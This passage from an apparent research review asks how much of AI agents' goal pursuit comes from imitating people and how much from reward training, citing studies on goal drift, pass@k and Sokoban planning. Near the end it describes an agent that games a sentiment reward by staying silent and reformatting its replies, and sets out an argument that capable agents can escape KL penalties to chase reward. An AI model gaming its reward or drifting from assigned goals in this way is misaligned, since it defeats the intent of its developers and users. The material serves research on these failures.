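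These scores can't show whether the models were more or less goal-directed than the people they learned from, because that would require measuring people's abilities and results on the same tasks. Post-training may also explain some of the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

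In the grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, another model with reward training, also chose fewer optimal moves the further it was from its goal, and its choices varied more. Much of this came from the size of the grid and the number of obstacles, and distance by itself mattered mainly in the larger grids. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key.

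### Continuing another agent's drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, and researchers can measure it within a single run. *Technical Report* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested over long runs, and linked the drift to the agents' growing tendency to continue patterns in their own records as those records got longer.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. An agent manages a simulated fund and has to maximize profit while messages from clients and colleagues push it to cut emissions instead. If the agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share invested in stocks that serve the wrong goal. OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini drifted during the 30 steps, while the scores of all the newer models stayed at or very near zero.

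Each newer model then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The instructions still called for profit, but the record showed 30 steps of an agent moving away from that goal. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning, which had both kept to the goal on their own, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Unclear instructions were part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini returned reliably only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Taking over a drifting record had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the task.

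A pure imitator would likely continue the drift. It predicts what comes next in a record, and an agent that has neglected its instructions for 30 steps will probably neglect them at the next one. Karvonen's chess networks seem to have done something similar when they played worse after random opening moves. All the models that Menon and colleagues tested had further training after pretraining, so the results don't show how strong this tendency is in a base model. They do suggest that further training doesn't always remove it.

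The same tendency can make a model keep a goal too long. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the original instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, matching the behavior in their own records. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal.

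## How much of the goal pursuit of today's AI agents comes from imitation?

AI agents can now operate computers, collaborate with people and carry out research projects, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026). They can work on long tasks without help, and in 2026 they proved theorems that no person had proved. Developers trained these systems first to predict human text and then on tasks that rewarded success. A new proof could depend on either stage or both, so these achievements don't settle whether a network trained on human behavior can surpass it.

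Pachocki describes the second stage as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". On this view, the ability comes from imitation and reward training brings it out. Other researchers think reward training creates abilities the pretrained model didn't have.

### How rewards change an imitator

In reward training, which often follows instruction tuning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common method. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and each attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

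$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ_r is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The formula doesn't ask what a person would have done.

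If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the main reason to think rewards only select among things the model already does. But what a model learns from one problem can help it with others, so it may eventually solve problems it always failed before.

Even pure selection could take an imitator beyond its demonstrators. Players in Vera's club make the winning rook sacrifice only one time in a hundred. If a copy of these players played games in groups of eight during reward training, about one group in thirteen would include the sacrifice. If the games with the sacrifice tended to end in wins, training would make it more common until the copy regularly played a move whose benefit none of its demonstrators could foresee. The copy might not foresee the benefit either, if it had only learned that such sacrifices work in similar positions.

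### Success within many attempts

To find out whether reward training adds abilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after it using pass@k. This measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Given n recorded attempts, of which c are correct, the estimate for one problem is

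$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a base model solves a geometry problem in 5% of attempts and an algebra problem in 2%. Reward training raises the first figure to 90%, but the model comes to rely on an approach that never works for the algebra problem, so the second falls to zero. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

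| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 24% | 50% |
| 32 | 64% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models. In mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that were reward-trained directly after pretraining, so instruction tuning couldn't explain the difference. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

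A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. The same crossover appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible, although the starting models there were already instruction-tuned.

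They also found that a base model gave high probability to its reward-trained version's solutions, as we would expect if training had only selected among solutions the base model could already produce. But they checked only two problems.

A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Unlike reward training, imitation gave the learner new abilities in this comparison. But DeepSeek-R1 had acquired much of its own reasoning ability through reward training.

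Pass@k is less suited to long tasks because it can make greater reliability look like a new ability. Suppose a task has twenty stages, and a base model gets through each one half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail if given 256. If reward training raises its success at each stage to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. It would then seem to have gained a new ability, even though the base model could already do each stage. Some of what agents accomplish on long tasks could therefore come from selection, provided they can learn the stages from shorter tasks or from partial rewards.

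### Longer chains and new strategies

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled exactly what their models had imitated by pretraining small transformers from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations to solve. They then rewarded the models for solving harder problems, and in testing counted a solution only if every step was correct.

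On problems with up to ten operations, reward training raised success on the first attempt but not pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. When the models instead trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could already sometimes solve, they also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved in 128 attempts. In the best cases, pass@128 rose by 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were much too hard didn't help.

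This is good evidence that rewards can teach an imitator to complete longer chains of reasoning than any in its data. Imitation alone took the models slightly past ten operations, though not reliably. But the longer problems used the same kinds of operation, so the models didn't need a new strategy.

Reward training sometimes works even when the model starts out solving none of the problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for an imaginary factory that sorts robots by the colors on their tapes. The researchers had invented the programming language, so the model couldn't have seen it in pretraining. It solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 training steps they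 went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

Two results from 2026 also favor the view that rewards add abilities. *AuXSpec* (2026) studies a model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reward training and one only before it. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions that require two searches, where the second depends on what the first finds.

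| Task | Attempts per problem | Solved before reward training | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-factory programs | 128 | 0% | 100% |
| Program specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Questions requiring two linked searches | 64 | 77% | 81% |

All the starting models in the table had already received further training after pretraining, so these results don't compare reward with pure imitation of human text. The third gain is also small. The reward-trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If the two were equally able, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

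Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of the starting model to imitate expert solutions to the problems used in reward training. This imitator solved only 73% of the two-search questions. Only the reward-trained agent could solve nine of the questions, and only the imitator could solve one. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Reward training seems to have taught the agent something about using search results that the expert examples didn't teach the imitator.

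But reward training may not supply a strategy that the model lacks entirely. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model by imitation to solve arithmetic puzzles. Some versions learned only to work forward from the starting number, others only to work backward from the result, and others learned both but chose between them at random. Each method suited a different half of the puzzles. After reward training on harder puzzles, the versions with one method leveled off at about 60% and 50%, while those with both exceeded 95%. The versions with both methods had learned which to use, but the others hadn't invented the method they lacked. Similarly, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reward-trained models had almost no success on most mathematics problems that required a new kind of solution.

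Cai and colleagues combined imitation with reward training. Across five models, ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In the combined method, the models imitated a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of what each could solve, then went through reward training, and repeated this three times. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. The few demonstrations apparently gave the models successes that the rewards could then strengthen.

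How much reward training adds therefore depends on what the model has already imitated and which problems it practices on. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning to solve hard problems can make a model forget how to solve easier ones, so a new ability may not show up in the average score. The controlled experiments used small models, so they can't show whether the much larger reward training behind the strongest agents of 2026 produced new strategies.

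Some hidden planning probably comes from pretraining, since base versions of Gemma can already plan a rhyme. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### Planning with no one to imitate

Rewards can also produce planning without any imitation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a network that learned to plan in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 250 million steps of its own play. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so a careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable many steps later. The network had no search program and no separate model of the puzzle, but it could process each position several times before moving.

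The researchers guessed that a planner would track, for every square on the board, whether and from which direction the player will next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. Linear probes recovered both facts from the network's activations far better than from the board itself. Together, the probes' predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

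To test whether these routes guided the network's moves, the researchers built 200 puzzles with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. They changed the activations to mark the short way as "never" and to point toward the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved 98.8% of the walking puzzles and 80.6% of the pushing puzzles by the long way. When they based the changes on untrained probes instead, the figures were only 27.8% and 4.1%.

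The network also seems to find its plans by searching. In the examples the researchers examined, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. In another test, the researchers made the network stand still for its first five steps. During the wait, the plan in its activations became a better predictor of its later moves, as we would expect if it was still searching. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point when probes could read its plans well.

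This is stronger evidence of planning than most studies of language models provide, because it covers how the plan forms as well as how it affects behavior. But the puzzles are small, and the network's activations have the same grid layout as the board, which may make such plans easier to learn. The researchers say it is still unknown whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

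So an agent that plans didn't necessarily learn to plan from people. But the Sokoban result doesn't mean that a language agent could do without imitation, because a network that wrote random text would practically never produce a correct proof, and rewards for correct proofs would have nothing to strengthen.

### Keeping an agent close to an imitator

Developers who penalize an agent's KL divergence from the base model hope to keep it from doing anything people wouldn't do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this may fail for a very capable agent, even if the people it learned from are entirely trustworthy:

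1. The reward doesn't capture everything the developers want, so an agent that gets nearly the maximum reward may behave badly.
2. An ideal imitator never fully rules out a sudden change of behavior in a new situation, least of all a change with a short description.
3. "Find the actions that earn the most reward" has a short description, even when the actions themselves are complicated.
4. The agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward at a modest penalty, although no demonstrator would have done so.

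The problem arises because the penalty measures distance from the imitator instead of from the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators would never take a certain action, but their imitator takes it with a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes it diverges from the imitator by ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats on that step, while its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

The agent may also incur most of the penalty only once. Suppose an imitator of teachers assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a teacher ignoring a student's remark. Because it predicts each step from the record so far, it raises the probability of another silence to 10% after one silence, 50% after two, and 90% after three. An agent that stays silent four times incurs a penalty of 6.9 + 2.3 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 10 nats, and further silence adds almost nothing.

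Cohen and colleagues found something very similar in their experiment with Mixtral. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation to 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

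An empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. With the larger limit, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and the agent accumulated rewards for the empty replies. It also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit. With the smaller limit, it couldn't do this as consistently, but it used nearly all of its allowance trying to. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the teacher played by the base model better than the one played by the agent 88.7% of the time with the larger limit and 84.7% with the smaller one.

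A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly fails to answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the base model that imitates them. Making the conversations longer under the same total limit didn't reduce the silence, because the agent had more time left after the switch.

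The experiment doesn't test the third step, because silence has a short description whether or not it earns the most reward. It also doesn't show long-range planning, since the agent could have found the trick by trial and error. In theory, using the cautious imitator that asks for help would solve the problem, because an agent that stays close to it is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator.

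Some training recipes leave out the penalty. Yue and colleagues omitted it when they compared reward-training methods, to avoid limiting what the models could learn. Without the penalty, training pushes an agent to drop any of its demonstrators' restraint that reduces its reward, though it may keep the rest.
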